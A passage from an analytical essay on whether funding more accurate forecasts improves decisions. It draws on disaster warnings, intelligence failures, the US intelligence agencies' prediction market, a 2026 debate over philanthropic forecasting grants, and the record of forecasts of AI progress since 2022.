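Better forecasts might have helped as well. Because the thresholds were rigid, a single-run forecast closer to the actual rainfall would have triggered the red alert by itself. Researchers have since simulated the flood with a much more detailed model that predicts the water's effect on particular buildings. According to PreventionWeb's *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding*, the model could have given 17 hours' notice, though the researchers had the advantage of working after the event. Forecasts for individual buildings could also help people understand how severe a flood will be, which more sirens would not. In one German survey that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite, about a third of respondents had received no warning, and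 85% of those who had received one did not expect very severe flooding. But 46% of those warned did not know what to do, and a flood map would have been little help to them. Hannah Cloke, a flood forecaster who worked on the Luxembourg study, says in University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* that investments in warning technology reduce risk only when people can act on uncertain information before the flood.

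### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

All these reconstructions share the weakness of being written by people who knew what happened next. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that this research was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how unfairly people had blamed the fleet's commander for missing signals buried in noise.

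Writers can also pass the bias on to readers. Four studies in the dissertation *I knew it all along* found that more biased writers produce more distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's bias. Reviews that draw on published histories of famous disasters, such as the weather review, could therefore inherit their writers' bias.

The political scientist Christoph Meyer noticed that journalists often said decision-makers had disregarded excellent warnings, and he wondered whether the warnings had really been so good. To test the claim, he and two colleagues studied warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They followed these warnings through the governments of the US, the UK and Germany, as well as the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*,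 the opening chapter of their book *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone, which may fail even if the recipient is open-minded.

Rwanda is the hardest test because it is the standard example of missing political will. At least 500,000 people died in the genocide that began there in April 1994. An author who lived in the country before the genocide writes in Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda?* (2015) that there were "ample warnings that violence was approaching". Meyer and colleagues re-examined the sources that such accounts cite and report in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) that most contained no actual warning. Many were indications, facts that pointed towards violence without anyone saying it was coming, and the overall picture was more ambiguous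 than later writers claimed.

Two documents from February 1994, published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, illustrate the mixed warnings officials received about Rwanda. Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, warned that continued political stalemate could lead to "an irreversible explosion of violence". The American ambassador in Kigali raised the possibility of a military coup but added that "serious evidence" of a plan was lacking. Claes's warning clearly deserved more attention in light of the genocide that began in April, but an official who read both documents in February had some reason to wait for more information.

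The older reading is still right in one important respect. Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, received secret intelligence about a genocide plot and believed it enough to start planning an intervention. According to *Preventing the Bloodbath*, his superiors in New York held him back because they sensed that the major powers, above all the United States, were not committed. Meyer and colleagues don't deny that a lack of will was a problem in Rwanda, but they find that the lack of persuasive communication was at least as big a problem. This weakens the case for funding only response but does not make a case for funding only forecasts.

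### What made warnings persuasive

Meyer and colleagues used the other three conflicts to help explain why some warnings persuade and others don't. They used Darfur to study individual officials, Georgia to compare EU member states, and Ukraine to look inside the EU's institutions. Many of the analyses they examined across their cases were not presented as warnings, or hid the warning under qualifications in routine reporting.

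Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), names six main influences on whether a warning persuades. One is how hard the case is to diagnose. Two concern the people giving the warning: how capable and credible the officials inside government are, and whether a few respected outsiders, such as journalists or charity staff, take up the cause. The other three are how much the recipient's country has at stake, how many other crises compete for attention, and which policies the recipient already favours.

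Greater accuracy could help with the first of these and, over time, with credibility. Money can also buy credibility more directly. Chiara De Franco, who co-wrote the book, writes in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) that the most effective warners are often seasoned officials who know whom to approach and when. She recommends regular meetings where analysts and decision-makers can build trust, and says that none of the governments and organisations she studied had adequate arrangements for them. She also questions the usual preference for early warnings, since a minister with a full agenda may find a very early one useless. The last three influences are mostly beyond a funder's control, because a grant can't, for example, reduce the number of other wars a foreign minister has to deal with.

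### Can better analysis remove the doubt?

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that better intelligence can only partly reduce doubt, because the evidence before an attack is ambiguous and reorganising the agencies that interpret it does not make it clearer. He blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. But he was also sceptical of remedies aimed at leaders, such as appointing devil's advocates or always planning for the worst case, because these tend to create new problems and leaders have little time for them. In a later book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures".

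One of Betts's footnotes repeats the story of a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 96% of those years, but that record would have been a bad reason for a minister to trust him, because his two mistakes were the world wars.

False alarms can make people less willing to act on later warnings. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had challenged the intelligence officers in May and lost credibility when no war came. In October he was right, but he could no longer persuade his colleagues. The failure to respond began with an earlier forecast, as those who favour forecasting would expect. Fewer false alarms might have made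 his colleagues more willing to act.

Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), is more hopeful than Betts, partly because he studied successes too. He compared the surprise at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers identified Japan's target, Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and the US fleet was waiting. He also compared terrorist attacks that succeeded with plots that failed. He found that prevention takes precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen, and that more imaginative analysis of broad dangers made less difference.

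Dahl later applied this to COVID-19. Experts had warned for years that a pandemic would come, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told Congress so. In the same testimony he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, environmental change and much else. In *Erik Dahl* (2023), an interview with his publisher, Georgetown University Press, Dahl asks where a decision-maker who wanted to act on all this would have started. Intelligence officers call such broad warnings strategic, and warnings of a specific event tactical. In *The COVID-19 intelligence failure* (2024), a review of Dahl's book on the pandemic, Ikani writes that Dahl found both that the tactical warnings came too late or lacked detail and that leaders were unreceptive. Dahl also thinks a different president would have done no better without earlier and more specific warning.

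A strategic warning can be accurate and give nobody a reason to act this week. Funders who judge forecasters only by their Brier scores could end up paying for such warnings. Britain's 2025 forecast that AI would help attackers exploit unpatched flaws was strategic. A tactical warning would tell the invented water company which flaw in its pump controls a new model had just exploited. Strategic warnings are still useful because they can justify paying for sensors and analysts years before those can produce tactical warnings. Part of Dahl's complaint about the pandemic is that the strategic warnings failed to prompt that investment.

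Specific warnings usually come late, however. Codebreakers gave Nimitz a few weeks, which was enough only because he already had ships and crews.

### Ready for the wrong disease

Britain's experience of COVID-19 fits neither explanation well. The government had long ranked pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks. It had a 2011 national strategy and a stockpile of antiviral drugs, so leaders had believed the warning and spent money on it. But the influenza drugs didn't work against the coronavirus. Planners had also assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza from spreading, so the strategy focused on coping with illness and deaths. That left the country with little capacity for large-scale testing and contact tracing. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with a strategy that was out of date and hard to adapt.

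Part of the fault lay in the forecast. The UK government's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only up to 100 from an outbreak of some other new infectious disease. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between continents, so the government could have forecast a much wider range of deaths, even though nobody could have named the virus in 2017. A wider range might have justified building laboratories that could test for any virus.

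Those laboratories would also have been useful in an influenza pandemic, which makes them close to a no-regret measure, whereas the antiviral stockpile was preparation for one disease. The same distinction applies to readiness for AI threats. If the water company spends its whole budget rehearsing how to run its pumps by hand, it will have gained little if criminals steal its customers' bank details instead.

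### The cases that nobody counts

Most research on the gap between warning and response starts with a disaster and works backwards, so it leaves out false alarms and warnings that worked. In a podcast with Betts, the US Army War College's War Room says that thwarted attacks are far more numerous than successful ones but attract less attention. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet such failures are inevitable. If that is right, finding such a signal afterwards is weak evidence that anyone should have acted on it.

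The invented water company shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose researchers observed 100 similar companies for ten years each, or 1,000 company-years. At the rates used earlier, criminals would attempt 100 attacks. The agency would warn of 70, miss 30, and issue 180 false alarms. For simplicity, assume that acting on a correct warning stops the attack completely.

| In 1,000 company-years | Companies act on 20% of warnings | Companies act on 80% of warnings |
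|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped after a warning | 14 | 56 |
| Disasters after an ignored warning | 56 | 14 |
| Disasters without a warning | 30 | 30 |
| Share of disasters with an ignored warning | 65% | 32% |
| The same share if hindsight adds 20 "warnings" that nobody gave | 88% | 77% |

In both columns, whenever a disaster followed a warning, the company had ignored the warning. This was inevitable, because a company that had acted would have had no disaster. A historian who kept finding this pattern might conclude that companies never listen, even if they act on four warnings out of five.

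The share of all disasters that came after a warning is more informative, since it is twice as high when companies respond poorly as when they respond well. But researchers have to identify warnings correctly. If they mistake vague signs for warnings in 20 of the 30 disasters that nobody warned of, the share becomes 88% for a negligent industry and 77% for a conscientious one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The Rwanda chapter claims that researchers made this kind of mistake about that genocide.

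Successes can also damage the agency's reputation, because an attack that the attacker calls off looks like a false alarm. If none of the stopped attacks in the table leave a trace, 194 of the agency's 250 warnings (78%) appear to be false alarms when companies act on 20% of warnings. When companies act on 80%, 236 (94%) do. A better response therefore makes the forecasters look less accurate, which may make it harder to keep companies responding.

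Comparisons can reduce these problems. Dahl, for example, uses failed plots, although plots that the police broke up are much easier to find than those the plotters quietly dropped. Another comparison is between France's heatwaves of 2003 and 2006. After the first, France invested in public awareness and preparation, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that the second did less harm. European forecasters had already predicted the weather pattern behind the 2003 heatwave, so the difference probably owes more to the response than to the forecast, though the heatwaves themselves also differed. The same researchers call for more studies that compare disasters with non-disasters.

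The most useful study for a funder would start from the warnings. Researchers would take every warning an agency issued over several years, without knowing the outcomes, and record who received it, what they did and what happened next. They could then estimate how often people act on warnings and the false-alarm rate they face, neither of which can be estimated from a collection of disasters. A single well-documented case such as Nargis can show that a good forecast is not enough, but not how often good forecasts go unused. The researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a warning. Proctor (2024), writing about the US intelligence agencies, found "surprisingly little consensus" on how to define one, even after decades of writing on the subject.

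## Have more accurate forecasts changed decisions?

Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence agencies paid for better forecasts. Researchers found that the forecasts were better, and the agencies had years to use them. This comes closer to testing whether better forecasts change decisions than studies of ignored warnings do, since those usually start with a disaster and look back for the forecast.

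### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Officials traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts.

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also sponsored a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities from the forecasts of a crowd of volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to resist common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened. It also put them in teams and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, the superforecasters.

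In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that both methods often beat traditional intelligence analysis, and that ACE beat the market. Yet one official they interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like ACE's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the winning team's training course.

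No agency took on the market permanently either. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

The citation count is one person's estimate, and citations are an imperfect measure of influence. An analyst might have changed an assessment after looking at the market without mentioning it, especially since the same official suggested that the market's output was awkward to cite in the required format. A report can also cite a forecast that no policymaker reads. Still, two citations a year is very few for a system with thousands of users, and the market probably didn't change many decisions.

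### Why analysts and policymakers didn't use it

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or ACE. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, with a median of 12 years in government. The researchers recorded which of five possible explanations, taken from earlier studies, each interviewee's answer supported. An answer could support several.

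| Barrier | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing from using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers can't act on a probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | People don't know the forecasts' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new system |
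| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

None of these complaints is that the forecasts were too inaccurate. Doubts about efficacy come closest, but the remedy for those is to publicise the forecasters' existing record. One analyst said he "truly did not know it was valuable at all" and had thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues.

Some people had reasons to avoid prediction markets even if they knew the markets' track record. A market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's, which threatens managers who have built careers on their expertise, and it also records who was wrong.

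One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true, depending on what acting costs. The invented water company averts a loss of 500 if it acts and an attack comes. If acting costs 60, the company should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 12%, so both 20% and 40% lead to the same decision. If acting cost 150, the threshold would be 30%, and the company should act at 40% but not at 20%. Forecasters can't know which situation they are in without asking the people who will make the decision.

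The study's main weakness is that its percentages come from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent. That question invites people to suggest a sponsor or a responsible office, so it probably favoured the institutional explanations over complaints about the software. The researchers also found their interviewees mainly through forecasting projects and their own academic contacts, and Friedman and Horowitz had both published research with Mellers and Tetlock. They counted an answer as supporting an explanation if any one of the three researchers thought it did. The interviews are good evidence of what well-informed insiders believed, but they can't show what would have happened if the agencies had removed any of the barriers.

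Most interviewees who blamed a lack of interest thought one powerful champion could overcome it, ideally someone who controlled a budget and asked to see the crowd's forecast. One interviewee suggested collecting stories about forecasts that had changed a senior official's mind, and thought a few of these would encourage analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

### Should donors stop paying for forecasting?

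Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced a forecasting programme in February 2024 (Tereick, *New Grantmaking Program*, 2024). Two years later it decided to close the programme, and it says its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though other funds still make "key forecasting grants". Its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools had offered $8–10 million, but the foundation now expects to support fewer projects than it had planned. The foundation gives no reason in either notice, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the grants had worked.

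Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. He addressed his post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), to effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026), but he and Abramovitch disagree less than the titles suggest.

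Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. By mid-2025 Open Philanthropy listed 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, and a commenter on Abramovitch's post puts the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 at $15.9 million. Even if those totals do not overlap, they add up to only about $60 million, so the rest would have to come from other donors, investments in forecasting companies and grants from other programmes. Abramovitch also agreed to correct his claim that the Swift Centre, a consultancy that helps institutions use forecasts, had received millions. But his argument does not depend on the full $100 million, because $60 million should also have produced visible results.

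He knows of no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity.

Rosenberg replies that much of the influence is confidential. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies. His most specific public example is a grant programme. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks expected AI models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks.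 The public announcement cites the tournament, and people told the institute that it had played a part.

This is a real but modest example of forecasts contributing to a decision. The foundation was already paying for forecasting, so it was unusually receptive, and Rosenberg claims only that the tournament "partially inspired" the programme. To show that the programme averted harm, someone would also need evidence that the new benchmarks led a company or government to act more safely.

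Rosenberg also lists citations by newspapers, by RAND and in the *International AI Safety Report*. Citations show that people read the work, but not that it improved their decisions. One critic in the comments suggested that the institute's advice might have made companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had rated human extinction from AI as very unlikely, which the critic thought plainly wrong. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That weakens the objection, although both groups could be wrong.

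The two also disagree about how long donors should wait. Abramovitch thinks the grants should have produced results by now. According to Rosenberg, targeted efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers largely began in the last few years, and his institute is only a little over three years old. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, also thinks it is too early to judge. In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the LessWrong version of the post, one forecaster conceded that the record "isn't great" but expected crowd forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because forecasters will have better trends to extrapolate and will find it easier to write precise questions. Asking for patience is reasonable for new methods and new kinds of question, but less convincing for crowd probabilities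 in general, since the intelligence agencies had a decade to use theirs.

Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were very useful, money would flow to forecasting teams and important questions. Instead, donors have paid for platforms and tools, while the commercial markets have grown by taking bets on sport and the price of bitcoin. The Founders Pledge staff member partly agrees, because good forecasters would be better paid if their work were so valuable. But the Swift Centre says that most of its income comes from organisations that want to use forecasts in their decisions. We would also expect weak demand for any information that people can read without paying. In the earlier example, a better forecast helped 114 water companies at once, yet each would have preferred to let another company buy it.

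Even if Abramovitch is right about the past, the next grant would not necessarily be wasted. A poor average return on platforms is weak evidence about the marginal return on something else, such as placing forecasters in a ministry. When a commenter made a similar point, Abramovitch compared it to the founders of a start-up with poor sales saying that all they need is better marketing. The comparison is a fair warning but not decisive, because ministries adopt even useful tools much more slowly than consumers do.

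Rosenberg concedes that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream" he had for it, and he is uncertain whether it will have enough impact in future. He also acknowledges that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute still finds it difficult to fit its forecasts to what decision-makers need. He promised a fuller account of its impact. His post still listed that account as forthcoming in late October 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

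Both men discuss their interests openly. Rosenberg's salary depends on forecasting grants. Abramovitch has a high rank and some winnings from prediction markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. This makes his scepticism somewhat more credible. The Swift Centre sells help with using forecasts, and its director believes that donors have spent too little on helping institutions use them and too much on platforms and research.

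An independent assessor with access to the confidential cases could settle part of the dispute. Rosenberg says that the institute's funders have assessed these cases, but the funders are judging their own grants. Abramovitch has offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He suggests estimating how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely the institute made it. Suppose an AI company adopted a safeguard that averted $200 million in harm, and the institute's forecasts raised the chance of this by five percentage points. The forecasts would then have been worth $10 million. The five points would be hard to estimate, because the company may have wanted the safeguard anyway and used the forecast to justify it. An assessor would need documents written before the forecast that show what the company intended to do.

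### What happens to a percentage in a ministry

The Swift Centre's director used to be a policy adviser at the British Treasury, where he led the team working on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. He says officials ignore percentages. When an adviser puts a raw probability into a paper for a minister, the minister's private office or a senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. If the probability does reach the minister, they may not know what to do with it. The director recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

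He thinks the trouble often starts earlier, with the question. Forecasters spend weeks defining exactly what would count as a yes, while senior officials are still working out which risks to look at. He says people who build AI forecasting tools for government hear the same request for help finding the right questions.

In his view, numbers are most useful for revealing disagreements. Two officials can both call an attack "likely" and leave the meeting believing that they agree, even if one means 50% and the other 90%. If they write the numbers down, they can see that they disagree and discuss why. Slightly more accurate forecasts would make little difference for that purpose. The Founders Pledge staff member makes a similar point in the comments on Abramovitch's post, doubting that any important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%.

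The founder of Cultivate Labs has run internal prediction markets for companies and governments since 2006, and his two firms have worked with more than 150 organisations. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results, never because the predictions were not accurate enough. He describes managers who ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of late product launches and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

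These accounts agree with the intelligence interviews, but they all come from people who believe in forecasting and are explaining why others have not adopted it. A client who privately thought the forecasts were poor might blame low participation to be polite. The company examples are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how accurate the forecasts were or how many inaccurate ones the managers were right to ignore.

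The accounts also mix two different failures. A manager who learns that a product will be late and does nothing lacks the will to respond. An official who receives a precise forecast that no pending decision depends on may be right to ignore it, however willing they are to act. In the cost-loss model, that forecast has zero value. Fixing this second failure means spending forecasting money on more relevant forecasts, even though this doesn't make them more accurate.

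In some cases decision-makers were willing to use forecasts, but the forecasts weren't good enough. An experienced forecaster who reviewed several projects aimed at effective-altruist organisations found that questions about AI progress and animal welfare typically attracted only 25 to 45 forecasters, many of whom seemed to make small adjustments to the existing crowd estimate. This forecaster would not have relied heavily on the results for an important decision, and doubted that decision-makers' unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle in that community. Leaderboards contributed to the problem by rewarding people for making quick predictions on many questions and keeping their reasoning to themselves, when the important questions needed days of research and shared arguments.

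### From prediction to policy strategy

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, attracted wide attention in 2025, but Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees little sign that such work changed what policy organisations did. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), he argues that plenty of people forecast AI progress and plenty draft and advocate policies, but almost nobody works out the political strategy that should connect the two, such as which allies to seek or which law to propose in light of a forecast.

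Leicht blames this gap for several of the AI safety movement's defeats. In 2023 its advocates pushed for rules without allowing for how AI and its politics would change. As the technology became more valuable, governments had more to gain from it and the international safety summits lost their purpose. The advocates had also become associated with one political party, and a new US administration repealed the executive order they had supported. Some of their proposals applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That measure became a less precise guide to danger, which contributed to the veto of SB-1047, a California safety bill. Leicht argues that the advocates could have seen much of this coming if they had taken their own predictions more seriously.

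That claim needs some caution because Leicht makes it in hindsight and cites no 2023 forecasts that put probabilities on these outcomes. Several of the surprises were also political, and even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not have shown how the next president would treat an executive order. Part of what Leicht calls a failure of translation may therefore have been a lack of political forecasts.

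His argument that timing matters is stronger. Politicians have few settled positions on AI, so a major event, such as the first serious case of misuse or the first obvious wave of job losses, can briefly make new laws possible. That chance may pass before an organisation can draft a proposal and find allies. Leicht therefore wants each organisation to bet on one prediction and prepare for it thoroughly. A group that expects job losses to come first should work with trade unions now, so that it has their trust when the layoffs start. If something else happens first, the group may become nearly irrelevant. Leicht accepts that risk because other groups will have prepared for other events.

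This is the opposite of a no-regret measure, and it makes accurate forecasts more valuable. Learning which of five possible futures is most likely helps a group that must choose one far more than a group that prepares equally for all five. A funder who supports a group for each future also needs a forecast to decide how much to give each. Leicht's proposal is therefore a reason to pay for both translators and forecasters, provided the forecasters can tell which of the five futures are more likely. He thinks these organisations can predict what is coming better than most of their rivals can, which may be enough, since in politics they only need to be better prepared than the competition.

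### Designs meant to get forecasts used

People on both sides of the funding dispute want forecasts that fit decisions better, and they have proposed several ways to get them.

A conditional forecast estimates what would happen under a given condition, such as the adoption of a policy. In its request for proposals, Coefficient Giving pointed out that most people would do nothing differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. A forecast of carbon emissions with and without a particular tax is more useful because it compares options that a government has. Rosenberg likewise finds that decision-makers often benefit most from forecasts of how much a given safeguard would reduce a risk, and says that prediction markets have no good way to produce them.

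A forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted can mix the policy's effects with what its adoption reveals about the threat. Suppose a regulator will order water companies to disconnect their pump controls only if it sees attacks coming. Traders might correctly put the chance of a successful attack at 30% if the regulator issues the order and 20% if it doesn't, even though the order makes every company safer. A minister who thought the order caused the difference would cancel it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking experts directly what the order would change, but nobody can score the answers properly because only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

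Another approach is to let decision-makers set the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo written for the US administration that took office in 2025, argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were relevant to policy. It proposes that officials from bodies such as the National Security Council help to write the questions, that regular intelligence briefings include the resulting forecasts, and that someone later review how those forecasts influenced decisions. The review would be especially valuable, because nobody can say what the first market achieved without one. However, the memo offers no evidence that such a programme would do better, and officials who don't yet know what to ask would need help before they could write a question.

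A more forceful option is to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in intelligence reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty per cent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported such a rule. Some of the others feared that analysts would comply without seriously considering the forecast.

Explaining forecasts might also help. Only 8% of the interviewees had named a lack of transparency as a barrier, but most wanted any crowd forecast in a report to come with an explanation of how the crowd produced it. Coefficient Giving thought a record of accuracy was often not enough to convince decision-makers, and offered to fund AI tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast. The founder of Cultivate Labs now presents forecasts as part of a broader description of a few plausible futures, because he finds that senior people think in those terms. He also wants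 research on agreements in which leaders decide in advance how a forecast will affect a decision, much as some aid agencies already do with disaster money.

Forecasters can also work inside the institution. The Swift Centre's director wrote in the comments on Abramovitch's post that his team was advising a British minister's staff on a central policy, and that he was about to join an influential decision-making committee on secondment. Founders Pledge has paid to set up a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. The staff member who investigated that grant found that almost everyone consulted valued the process more than the probabilities, because it made people write clear questions and bring their disagreements into the open. Grants of this kind go to forecasters but mostly pay for better decision-making, so they count at least partly as spending on responsiveness.

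There is little public evidence that any of these designs works. Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which more precise probabilities influenced the decisions of national security professionals, which suggests that some officials will use percentages if given them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, provided forecasts to officials in El Paso and at Virginia's health department. The press reported that the El Paso government found them useful, but nobody seems to have measured how they affected decisions.

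Academic research offers a clearer case. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, says in the same discussion that she would no longer run an experiment without first using forecasts to help decide how many participants it needs. These forecasts answer a question that researchers have to settle anyway, and researchers can act on the answer by themselves, whereas a minister deciding whether to restrict an AI model has neither advantage.

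Vivalt is also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and said she knew of no earlier one. Such a trial could give forecasts to some teams in a large institution but not others, then compare their decisions. If every team recorded its intended decision beforehand, researchers could also see which forecasts changed plans. Showing that the changed decisions were better would take longer, particularly for rare threats, because it can be years before anyone can tell a sensible precaution from a wasted one.

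## How much more accurate could forecasts of AI threats become?

Since 2022, forecasts of AI have missed by wide margins, usually because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. People who doubt that forecasting deserves more money often say that no official would act differently at 65% than at 63%. They assume that forecasts are already about as accurate as they can be, but the errors have been far larger than two percentage points.

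### The record since 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about long-term risks. It asked superforecasters and subject experts how AI models would score on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual result.

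| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who had said 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. The four surprises probably share a cause, so they count for less than four separate mistakes would. The forecasters also overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.6 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

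The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since the summer of 2025, and its members have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In April and May 2026, they forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' forecast implied that the length would double about every seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had already estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, though on a different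 test.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares other LEAP forecasts with what happened. Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

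Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd notes that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

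Some forecasters have done much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research and slightly too optimistic about one of software repair. They did worse on the questions closest to real-world danger and use. They predicted a score of 62% on a test of professional hacking tasks, but models reached 82%, and they predicted about half the revenue that the leading companies earned.

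The LEAP panel had several more months of evidence than the newsletter readers when it forecast FrontierMath scores. If the two surveys counted scores in the same way, the panel's forecast was still much worse, so at least part of its error was avoidable.

### Room for improvement, or a limit?

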